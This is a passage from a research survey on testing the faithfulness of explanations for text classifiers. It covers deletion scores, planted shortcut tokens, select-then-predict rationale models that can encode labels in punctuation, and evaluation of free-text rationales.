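On the sentence pairs, random search could find small selections of words that left the ordinary model as confident as the full text did, but it could no longer do so after the extra training. On the yes/no questions, the ranking of the two methods reversed, although their margins of error overlap. Hase and colleagues concluded that the scores are easier to raise when the inputs are out-of-distribution, because more selections then happen to make the model's confidence extreme.

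In 2018, Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs, while Hase and colleagues trained theirs to keep predicting the original label. The second target makes more sense for a deletion test. Because the deleted words are chosen at random during training, a well-trained model will learn how likely each label is given the words that remain, and the fall in a label's probability then shows how much evidence the deletion removed. Neither approach helps explain a model already in use, because both change the model first. Hase and colleagues also could not guarantee that their training removes the influence of the random seed.

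Another weakness of ROAR, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out, is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. The same could happen with text. If a method blanks out words like "waste" near the end of negative reviews and "delightful" near the start of positive ones, a new classifier could learn the label from the position of the gaps, making a good explanation method look bad.

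### Scores that rank the same methods differently

The ranking of explanation methods can depend on the score used to compare them. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four methods to a classifier's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Leave-one-out ranked first and LIME last on sufficiency, but the two swapped places when the score was the share of words that must be deleted before the label changes, a score suggested by Serrano and Smith's experiment.

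To find out which score to trust, Chan and colleagues defined a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

Nobody can tell for certain which of two real explanations is more faithful. The study therefore paired an explanation from an established method, u, with random numbers, v, and assumed that u was almost always more faithful. If that assumption fails for at most a small share ε of the pairs, the error in diagnosticity, D, is below ε. The study used 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset. The table gives average diagnosticity in per cent and the average number of model runs per text.

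| Score | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (rise in probability as words return, least important first) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of single deletions | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
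| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which performed best on average and needed little computation. The very low figure in the last row is mainly due to ties. Deleting one word seldom changes a label, so this score usually rates both explanations as equally bad. Counting deletions until the label changes has a different flaw. If the model gives an empty text the same label as the full text, even deleting the right words may never change the label.

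Even the best score ranks random numbers above a real explanation in about a quarter of the pairs, compared with half for a coin toss. Some of these may not be errors, since gradients sometimes did no better than random in DeYoung and colleagues' results. Two of the established methods, LIME and leave-one-out, also measure importance by deletion, which gives deletion scores an advantage here too.

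The two scores can disagree about the "cop story" without either being wrong. Sufficiency depends on whether a few words support the prediction on their own, and the other score depends on whether the rest of the sentence supports it without them. When a sentence contains several signs of praise, both can easily be true. This is a reason to report more than one score and to doubt any claim that a method is "most faithful" if it does not specify the test.

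### Scores that depend on the model

Researchers also use these scores to claim that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models in this way, and showed with two tiny linear models why the comparison can mislead. (AOPC, "area over the perturbation curve", is the average fall in output over a series of deletions.)

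Two linear models each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1, and output 1.0. The first uses the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each weight is exactly its input's contribution, so an explanation that lists the weights is perfectly faithful. Deleting the first model's inputs one by one, from most to least important, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

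Interactions between inputs have a similar effect. If a model needs only one of "waste of time" and "leave the theater" for a negative label, deleting one of them changes nothing, so even the best possible ranking gains nothing from its first deletion. If the model needs both phrases, deleting either one changes the output. Edin and colleagues built one model of each kind, again with four inputs, and the highest possible comprehensiveness was 0.60 for the model that needs only one and 0.925 for the model that needs both.

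They found the same problem in real classifiers. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, they computed comprehensiveness for every possible order of deletion. The highest score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

Their correction rescales each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

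normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the lowest value is 0.05 for both models, a score of 0.25 becomes 0.80 for the RoBERTa model and 0.27 for the BERT model. Trying every order is impossible for longer texts, since even 12 words have 479 million orders, so a search that extended only the most promising orders approximated the limits. This took about a minute for a text of 100 words and ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. News articles needed a far wider search than other texts before the limits stopped changing.

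Normalising often changed which model scored best. The rank correlation between the models' raw and normalised comprehensiveness was only 0.25 on the news articles, although it was 0.93 on IMDB reviews. The order of explanation methods within one model changed much less, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. Raw scores therefore seem adequate for choosing between LIME and gradients for a given classifier, but they are not adequate for claiming that a new kind of classifier has more faithful explanations.

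The normalised score still has the weaknesses of deletion. It gives the top mark to the deletion order that does the most damage, whatever the reason for the damage. Edin and colleagues used publicly available models without training them on damaged text, so some of the best orders may rank highly because of odd reactions like those Feng and colleagues found. They also had to use different substitutes for deleted words in different models. GPT-2 has no mask symbol, so they used its end-of-text marker, which does not normally appear in the middle of a sentence.

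### Planting a known shortcut

All of these disputes arise because nobody knows which words a trained model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance what the model would use. They studied shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but not in general. Earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". A developer looking for such a rule needs to know which explanation method would reveal it, because the methods can contradict each other. For one film review, the name "eastwood" was the most important word by one gradient measure and the least important by LIME.

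Bastings and colleagues invented new words that occur nowhere in the data, such as #0 and #1. They copied some of the training texts, inserted the new words at random positions and set the labels according to a rule. These copies enlarged the training set by 20%. They used three kinds of rule:

- A single word decides the label, so a text with #0 is negative and a text with #1 is positive.
- The word decides the label only if another invented word is also present.
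- Both words are present and their order decides the label.

For two-word rules, they also inserted just one of the words into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not succeed by reacting to a single word.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts whose labels followed the planted rule, LSTM and BERT classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the chance rate. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. The planted words must therefore have determined the labels of the test texts, and a faithful explanation should rank them highest. The main score is precision at k, the share of the k planted words that are among the k highest-ranked words. If the order of #0 and #1 decides the label and a heatmap's two darkest words are #0 and "waste", its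 precision is 0.5.

The out-of-distribution objection has little force against this test, because the test deletes nothing and the model has seen texts with the planted words in training. The test also measures what a developer wants to know. Bastings and colleagues report that some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well for BERT. Details that papers often omit, such as whether to take the gradient of the probability or of the score before the final σ function, could significantly change the results.

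The test has a known answer because it uses an artificial rule, which completely determines the label and depends on one or two words that have no other meaning. In a real review, the evidence may be spread over twenty words that each shift the prediction slightly, and a method that finds #0 every time may still rank those words badly. Bastings and colleagues restricted the test to rules about particular words because a heatmap is a poor way to display more abstract rules, such as those about grammar or the overlap between two sentences. For a classifier already in use, the test shows only which method would probably find a certain kind of shortcut, if the classifier has one.

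### The tests since 2024

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still the usual scores. Edin and colleagues described them in 2024 as the two main forms of a standard measure, and suspected that the alternatives share some of their limitations. They expected scores based on label changes to favour models that rely on few words, and expected monotonicity and the correlation score to struggle when words interact. ROAR is also still used. A version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) presented at a 2026 workshop lists studies up to 2025 that rely on it, and reports that ROAR and a related test have a persistent bias connected with how blurred an importance map is. The bias affects image explanations, and it is unclear whether heatmaps of separate words have an equivalent problem.

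Retraining is hardly practical for a large language model, which would have to be trained from scratch for each share of deleted words. Researchers who test such a model's written reasoning instead delete or alter steps of the reasoning without retraining the model. For classifiers, another option is a select-then-predict model, which builds the deletion into training.

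## Models that select their evidence before predicting, 2019–2026

Unlike deletion scores, select-then-predict models guarantee that the predictor never receives the words outside the rationale, but a rationale can meet this condition and still explain nothing.

Suppose that every film review in a collection contains at least one comma and one full stop. The selector (which Lei and colleagues called the generator) processes a whole review, including phrases such as "what a waste of time", but keeps only a single comma if the review is positive or a single full stop if it is negative. The predictor then needs only the rule that a comma means positive and a full stop means negative. If the selector always classifies the reviews correctly, the predictor's labels are also always correct, even though the model's explanation for a negative review is just a full stop.

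The original training loss does not prevent this. With the penalties used earlier, keeping "waste of time" adds 0.0021 to the loss, while keeping one full stop adds only 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015. Training may never arrive at the code, but if it does, the loss will not push the model away from it.

The predictor received only the full stop, so the guarantee holds. But the selector had to classify the review before it could choose the right mark. The selector used the words that led to the label, and the rationale contains no information about how it used them.

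### A second predictor for the unselected text

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, called such failures degeneration. They trained Lei and colleagues' model to give very short rationales for comments on a beer's appearance, and it tended to select colour words. For one positive review it selected "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Since most of these comments begin with a colour, a selector could use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that used the full text. These results suggest degeneration but don't prove it, because drinkers may also prefer some colours to others.

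Their remedy relies on the evidence that a code leaves behind. If the selector keeps only a full stop, "waste of time" is still in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and trained the selector to make it fail. If L₁ is the loss of the ordinary predictor and L₂ the loss of the second one, the selector's cost includes the term

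max(L₁ − L₂ + h, 0)

The penalty is zero only if the second predictor's loss exceeds the first's by at least the margin h. Suppose h is 0.5. With the punctuation code, both predictors do well, with losses of perhaps 0.1 and 0.2, so the penalty is 0.4. If the selector moves the real evidence into the rationale, L₂ might rise to 0.6, and the penalty would fall to zero.

They also built a selector that makes the hidden decision explicit by first predicting the label with an ordinary classifier, then using that label as an extra input when selecting words. The table gives results in per cent for classifying whole beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected, and for the harder task of classifying only the comments on appearance, with about eight words selected. As before, precision measures agreement with the human labels.

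| Model | Whole reviews, accuracy | Whole reviews, precision | Appearance comments, accuracy | Appearance comments, accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Original design, second predictor added | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, second predictor added | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

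The third row shows how a code appears in the results. On the appearance comments, accuracy was 87.0% using the rationale and 87.1% using the full text. But it was still 85.8% using only the unselected words, so removing the rationale took away almost none of the evidence. Adding the second predictor lowered accuracy on the unselected words to 73.6%, while accuracy on the rationale fell by less than two points.

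The second predictor helped the original design much less, perhaps because the original selector was worse at determining the label and had less information to encode. Even in the best case, the unselected words predicted the label far better than chance. Two human evaluators who saw only the unselected words guessed the label correctly in 63.5% of cases for the original model and 58.0% for the full new one.

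Another gap in the remedy is that the penalty makes the selector include the evidence but doesn't make the first predictor use it. A selector could keep both "waste of time" and the full stop. The second predictor would then fail, as intended, but the first could still ignore the phrase and rely on the full stop.

### Differentiable selection

The noisy gradient estimates of the original design were a separate problem. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, removed the need for them by letting a word be partly selected. For each word, their selector outputs two numbers, a and b. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

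k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

The model then multiplies the word's vector by z. The second line stretches k so that it can fall slightly below 0 or above 1, and the third clips it to that range, so z can be exactly 0 or 1. With a = b = 0.5, u values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give z values of 0, 0.575 and 1. Over all values of u, the word is dropped 16% of the time, fully kept 21% of the time and partly kept otherwise. Between 0 and 1, z changes smoothly with a and b, so ordinary gradient descent can train the model.

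The probability that z is exactly zero also has a simple formula, so the program can calculate the expected length of a rationale and adjust the length penalty during training until the model selects a chosen share of the text. In the original design, researchers had to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

On the beer ratings, the new model's precision was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Bastings and colleagues' own version of the original model, selecting the same share of words, reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%. On single sentences from film reviews with five possible labels, the new model was right 45.8% of the time using about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for the original design and 47.4% for a classifier given the full text.

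These are gains in accuracy and plausibility. The new method makes it easier to train a selector, including one that uses a code, because it does not penalise leaving evidence out. High precision on the beer ratings is also weak evidence that codes are rare elsewhere. Yu and colleagues found that their version of the original model had 90.1% precision when predicting ratings but 86.1% when predicting only positive or negative. They suggested that a numerical rating gives the selector more detailed feedback and less opportunity to use a code.

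### Separate training in FRESH

A code requires cooperation, because the predictor has to learn what the selector's choices mean while the selector learns which choices the predictor responds to. Jain and colleagues broke this loop in the method they called FRESH, short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier on the full texts and use it to give every word an importance score, from its attention weights or its gradients.
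2. Cut each text down to the highest-scoring words, or to the single passage with the highest total score. (A separate model can also learn to make this selection.)
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts alone.

The third model's performance never affects which words are selected, so no gradient has to pass through that step. The next table gives the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores of all classes) for the best version of each method. All three methods used BERT and kept the same share of each text.

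| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AG News articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

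FRESH did best on every dataset except the news articles, where Lei and colleagues' model was slightly ahead. It was also more stable. Over five random seeds on SST, the original design scored from 0.47 to 0.84, while the version of FRESH that used attention scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older models. Both tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the models' selections to the required length at test time, which gave the predictors inputs unlike those in training. Jain and colleagues also left BERT's lower layers unchanged to save computation, and noted that this may hurt models that replace words with zeros, such as Bastings and colleagues' model.

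FRESH gives the same guarantee as the original design. Its prediction is ŷ = pred(ext(x)), where ext shortens the text to an extract and pred classifies that extract, so two texts with the same extract must get the same label. Later researchers have called this property "certification of exclusion".

The guarantee applies to the extract as a whole, not to each word in it. The average film review in the data has 728 words, so a 30% extract has about 218, any of which may or may not have affected the label. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that FRESH can't narrow the extract further, doesn't explain why it selected these words, and leaves unclear how the final classifier uses them. The extract also explains only the new classifier, not the one from the first step.

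In a separate test of plausibility, people read extracts from 100 film reviews. They labelled 92% of the reviews correctly from FRESH's passages, 99% from human rationales and 84% from random passages of the same length, so a person can classify most film reviews from almost any 30% of the text. On the reading comprehension questions, people answered 69% correctly from FRESH's passages and 65% from random ones.

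### When readers misunderstand a faithful selection

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg asked what readers take a rationale to mean. A reader who sees "waste of time" highlighted in a review will probably assume either that the model summarised the review and then classified the summary, or that it made a prediction and then highlighted evidence for it. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. Its selector may already have made the prediction and chosen words that lead the predictor to the same result, which Jacovi and Goldberg call a "predict-select-predict" chain.

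They used the term Trojan explanations for rationales that carry information in a form the reader doesn't expect, such as the comma and the full stop. They tested whether trained models produce them by giving another classifier only the mask of kept and dropped positions, without the words, and having it predict the original model's decision. The table gives this classifier's accuracy in per cent.

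| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Except for the original design on clinical trials, the masks alone revealed much about the decision. Counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the IMDB rationales also predicted the original model's decision in 57.8% of cases, compared with 51.2% for the same counts in the full reviews, so the selection had made these superficial features more informative.

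Jacovi and Goldberg cautioned that this doesn't prove that the predictors use these signals. If reviewers tend to put praise at the beginning and complaints at the end, the masks for the two labels will differ even when the selector isn't encoding the label. FRESH's lower figures on three of the four datasets fit the idea that joint training encourages selectors to encode the label in their masks. FRESH's masks still contain some information about the label, which is not surprising, since the classifier that scores the words has learned to predict the label.

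A rationale can mislead even if it looks sensible. In another of their examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but it has learned from human rationales, and people avoid giving such a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead.

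Suppose that 60% of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative. If the selector keeps the word only when it has already classified a review as negative, and those classifications are right 95% of the time, then 95% of the reviews in which the predictor sees "disappointed" are negative. The predictor therefore learns to treat a weak clue as nearly conclusive. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the input would change the label, even though the rationale omits "Iran" and the predictor never sees it.

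This matters to anyone who wants to dispute a decision. A highlight that shows only the word "nice" from a long, mixed product review doesn't let a customer check whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision. Making highlights more plausible wouldn't help, because "disappointed" is already more plausible than "Iran".

Their alternative predicts before selecting evidence. A classifier labels the full text, a selector then looks for words that support the label, and the classifier has to give the same label when it receives only those words. Because the highlight is chosen after the decision, it can't be mistaken for its cause. Labeling the full text also avoids the loss of accuracy from predicting on fragments, which raised FRESH's error rate on SST from 10% to 19%.

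This approach loses the guarantee that the excluded words did not affect the prediction, since the classifier has used every word of the text. The check is also easy to pass. The one-word question "did", which kept the model's answer in Feng and colleagues' experiments, would pass it. Jacovi and Goldberg also trained their classifier on randomly shortened texts, which should make such cases rarer. They acknowledged that many different highlights can pass, and looked for those that explain why the model chose one label over a particular alternative.

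### Correlations that the selector creates

Since 2023, researchers have looked more closely at how codes arise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, found a real code much like the invented example. Given a beer review that complained of an aroma of "stale cereal grains", a model selected only a hyphen and correctly predicted a negative label.

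They also noticed that in some of their trained models, the predictor was accurate on rationales but failed on full texts. This is a symptom of a predictor that has learned a punctuation code, because a complete review contains both marks. A predictor that has learned to judge aroma should do well on a complete review, which contains all the evidence. Across five versions of a model for hotel reviews, the predictor was more accurate on full texts when the rationales agreed better with human ones.

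Their remedy is to train a classifier on full texts first and then freeze it. The selector must choose words from which this classifier can also predict the label, so it can't select just a hyphen. Earlier remedies, including Yu and colleagues' second predictor, added parts that were trained alongside the selector and could therefore adapt to a bad selection. The frozen classifier can't adapt, but it has to judge fragments, which it never saw in training. Agreement with human rationales (F1) improved by up to 8.6% over the best earlier method.

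Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argued that a code can develop even when the data contain no misleading pattern. Suppose that half of the reviews are positive and that every review contains a full stop, so full stops contain no information about the label. Early in training, the selector happens to keep a full stop in 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. Among the rationales with a full stop, 60% are therefore positive. The predictor starts to associate the full stop with positive reviews, and the selector can then lower the loss by keeping it in even more of them. The label Y is independent of the pattern T in the data (P(Y | T) = P(Y)), but not after selection by a particular selector g (P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y)).

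To support this, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, without rewarding it for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these practically random fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full texts got only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence.

This experiment is weaker support than it seems. The selector's choices had no reason to depend on the label, and the predictor did much worse on reviews outside the training set, so the result looks like ordinary memorisation. The experiment does show that a predictor's success in training can wrongly reinforce the selector's choices, which is enough to start the process the paper describes.

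Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words from a negative review to make the predictor output "positive", or from a positive review to make it output "negative". If the predictor relies on full stops, the attacker can fool it by selecting one from a negative review. The predictor is therefore trained to give both labels a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives the attacker's words. The attacker succeeded very often against models trained in the usual way, but only about half the time, close to chance, against models trained with the remedy.

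Some of the early successes may be harmless, because an attacker can also find real praise in a mixed review. Liu and colleagues showed that the predictor would still learn the right meaning of such words if positive words are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

### Rationales from BERT and larger models

The table shows Liu and colleagues' 2025 results on beer reviews. Scores are F1 for agreement with human rationales when the models select about 10% of the words. GRU models are related to LSTMs. "Shared encoder" is an earlier remedy in which the selector and predictor use the same encoder.

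| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, original design | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| GRU, original design with attacker | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
| GRU, shared encoder with attacker | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |
| BERT, original design | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| BERT, shared encoder | 26.4 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| BERT, shared encoder with attacker | 33.6 | 40.5 | 33.3 |

The attacker helped in every comparison, although the results for text come from a single random seed. The choice of encoder made a larger difference. BERT is a much stronger classifier than a GRU, yet its rationales agreed far less with human ones. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that the original design with BERT "consistently selects meaningless tokens". Yu and colleagues' analysis suggests that this happens because a code only works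 if the selector can determine the label, and BERT is better at that. None of these papers tests this explanation directly.

Researchers now usually measure success by agreement with people. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) calls precision against human annotations the key metric in the field. Liu and colleagues chose it because accuracy can't reveal a code. Precision exposes codes made of punctuation, but it would miss the colour words, because they come from the same sentences that people mark. Liu and colleagues also describe their aim as explaining the connection between a text and its label, rather than the output of a specific model, which is reasonable but different from faithfulness.

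General-purpose language models can now extract rationales too. Liu and colleagues report that their small models do about as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and sometimes better. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes a similar test, in which Llama either saw two worked examples or received further training. Its output was sometimes in the wrong format, and the test set no limit on the length of its rationales because such models count badly. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. A larger model might agree better with people, but it would still have the whole review in its prompt when it chose the label, so there would be no guarantee that the text outside the rationale hadn't affected its choice.

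Dai and Goebel (2026) continue research on the original design in *Learn from A Rationalist*, training small select-then-predict models to imitate a larger one. For each word, the small selector learns to match the larger selector's probability of keeping it, and the small predictor learns to match the larger predictor's output. On IMDB reviews cut to 256 tokens, the models keep about 10%, or 26 tokens. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds and report that the imitation significantly improves the small models' accuracy.

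The design guarantees only that the predictor used no unselected words, although they also write that it guarantees the selected words are the ones used for the prediction. Their models replace unselected words with zeros but keep the position of every word, so the predictor can also detect where the gaps are, the kind of signal that Jacovi and Goldberg had found informative. Imitation adds another risk, because if the larger model's selections contain a code, the small model will learn it too.

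## Explanations written in free text, 2018–2021

A select-then-predict model can select only words from its input, but the input sometimes doesn't state the reason for an answer. One question in CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A model could mark "with friends" as its rationale, but the reader would still have to supply the fact that connects these words to the answer. One annotator stated that fact: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Researchers call this kind of explanation a free-text rationale.

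### Two collections of written reasons

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs of SNLI. Each pair's label records whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck", and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Annotators saw the correct label, highlighted the essential words and then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. The researchers found an error rate of 9.6% in a sample of 1,000 explanations.

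Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected highlights and written explanations for 8,560 CommonsenseQA questions in a dataset called CoS-E, which let them compare the two kinds of explanation. A BERT classifier given only the question chose the right answer out of three 63.8% of the time. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, when it received human explanations with the question or instead of it.

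| Explanation | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Written explanation | 84.5 | 89.8 |

Rajani and colleagues concluded that written explanations contribute information beyond pointing to the useful words in the question. But some of that information was the answer itself, which the annotators knew and included in 58% of their explanations. When the classifier received only the 23% of explanations that shared no word with any answer choice, its accuracy was 67.6%. That was higher than with the question alone but lower than with highlights, although this condition had far fewer explanations.

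### Explaining before, after or alongside the answer

An explain-first model generates an explanation from the input and then predicts the label from that explanation. In Camburu and colleagues' version, a second network receives only the explanation, so its prediction must be based on that text. Select-then-predict models offer the same guarantee and carry the same risk that the first network encodes the label in its choice of words. Annotators often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment and "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs. The second network gave the right label for 96.8% of human explanations, but it could have learned to do much of this from the sentence patterns alone.

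In Rajani and colleagues' explain-first model, the classifier receives the question as well as the generated explanation. The explanations raised accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, but on a later version with five answer choices the model did slightly worse than BERT alone (55.7% against 56.7%). When the researchers paired 50 questions with misleading explanations, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. The explanations therefore influenced the answers, but the classifier could also use the question directly, so an explanation might omit something that affected the answer.

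An explain-afterwards model makes a prediction and then writes an explanation for it. Rajani and colleagues called this "rationalization" and reserved "reasoning" for explanations written without knowledge of the answer. A joint model learns both tasks in one network and usually outputs the label first, so it often explains afterwards too.

Camburu and colleagues compared a joint model of this kind with their explain-first model. The joint model labelled 84.0% of the pairs correctly, the same as a model without explanations, while the best explain-first model labelled 81.7% correctly. Among the first 100 test examples, the researchers considered only those each model had labelled correctly, and judged 34.7% of the joint model's explanations correct and 64.3% of the explain-first model's. They saw this as more reason to trust that the explain-first model gets its labels "for the right reasons".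 But such human grades measure plausibility, and the researchers had chosen the joint model's settings for label accuracy rather than explanation quality.

They graded the explanations by hand because automatic scores did not reliably separate correct explanations from wrong ones. The model's explanations had a BLEU score of 22.4 when compared with human ones, and human explanations scored 22.5 when compared with each other, even though most of the model's were wrong. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that researchers using e-SNLI still compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand for this reason.

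Another of Camburu and colleagues' experiments shows how a joint model's explanation could fail to reflect the way it chose its label. A network that received only the second sentence of each pair gave 66 correct labels in 100 examples, but only about 7 correct explanations. It could choose labels using accidental patterns in the data, such as the word "sleeping", which occurs mostly in contradictions. A joint model could use the same shortcut to choose its label and use both sentences to write a sensible explanation that doesn't mention the shortcut.

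*WT5?!* (2020) trained a joint model based on Google's T5, a language model that converts one text into another, and warned that such a model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Joint models were still popular, partly because explain-first models did badly on questions that require common sense. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith trained T5 to answer from human explanations, with and without the original input. Adding the input raised accuracy from 97.7% to 98.7% on e-SNLI, from 84.8% to 90.4% on CoS-E, and from 68.6% to 80.8% on the five-choice version of CoS-E. A good explanation is often not sufficient without its question. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" was meant to complement the question about the hamburger rather than replace it.

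### Contradictory explanations

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for inputs on which the explain-first e-SNLI model would contradict itself. For each of the model's explanations, their search had three steps:

1. Turn the explanation into a contradictory one, by deleting "not" or by switching to the sentence pattern of another label.
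2. Give this new explanation and the first sentence of the pair to a network trained to work backwards, which writes a new second sentence.
3. Run the original model on the new pair and check whether it produces one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

One pair began with a sentence about a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered "entailment" and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." When it was "The guy is outside", the model answered "contradiction" and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

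The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions. In a sample of 100, 82% involved realistic sentences, which suggests about 443 usable contradictions and a success rate of 4.5%. The true number is probably higher, because the search counted only exact matches. But the researchers found none in three attempts to search by hand, so an ordinary user might seldom see one.

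When a model's explanations for two decisions contradict each other, at least one decision was unsound or at least one explanation was unfaithful, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that is asked two questions about the same picture and writes in its first explanation that there is a dog and in its second that there isn't. If the model detected the dog only when processing the first question, both explanations are faithful, and the error was failing to detect the dog the second time.

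A similar reading is likely for the snowboarder example, because the e-SNLI model's second network received only "Snowboarding is not done outside" as input, so this sentence led to the wrong label. An absence of contradictions would not establish faithfulness either, since a model that always wrote sensible sentences unconnected with its decisions would also produce none.

### Explanations that give away the label

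An explanation that describes how a model reached its output should help an observer predict that output, a property called simulatability. The observer's accuracy alone is a flawed measure of this, because a model could get a perfect score by stating its output in each explanation, such as "the review is negative", without giving a reason.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. For input x, explanation e and model output ŷ, they defined the gain from one explanation as

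gain = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

where each term is 1 if the observer predicts ŷ correctly from the items after the bar, and 0 otherwise. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict ŷ from e alone. The adjusted score, LAS, is the average of two means:

LAS = ½ (mean gain of leaking explanations + mean gain of the others)

Suppose a film-review classifier produces 100 explanations. Of these, 80 leak the label, such as "the review is negative", and the other 20 are vague remarks, such as "the writer has strong opinions".

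| Explanations | Number | Right from the review alone | Right with the explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −10 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 92 | 18 |

The observer's accuracy is high, at 92%, and the raw gain is 18 points, but LAS is only (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5 because it gives the misleading remarks as much weight as the leaks. The correction is incomplete, since all 25 points in the first row could come from restating the label, and LAS still counts half of them.

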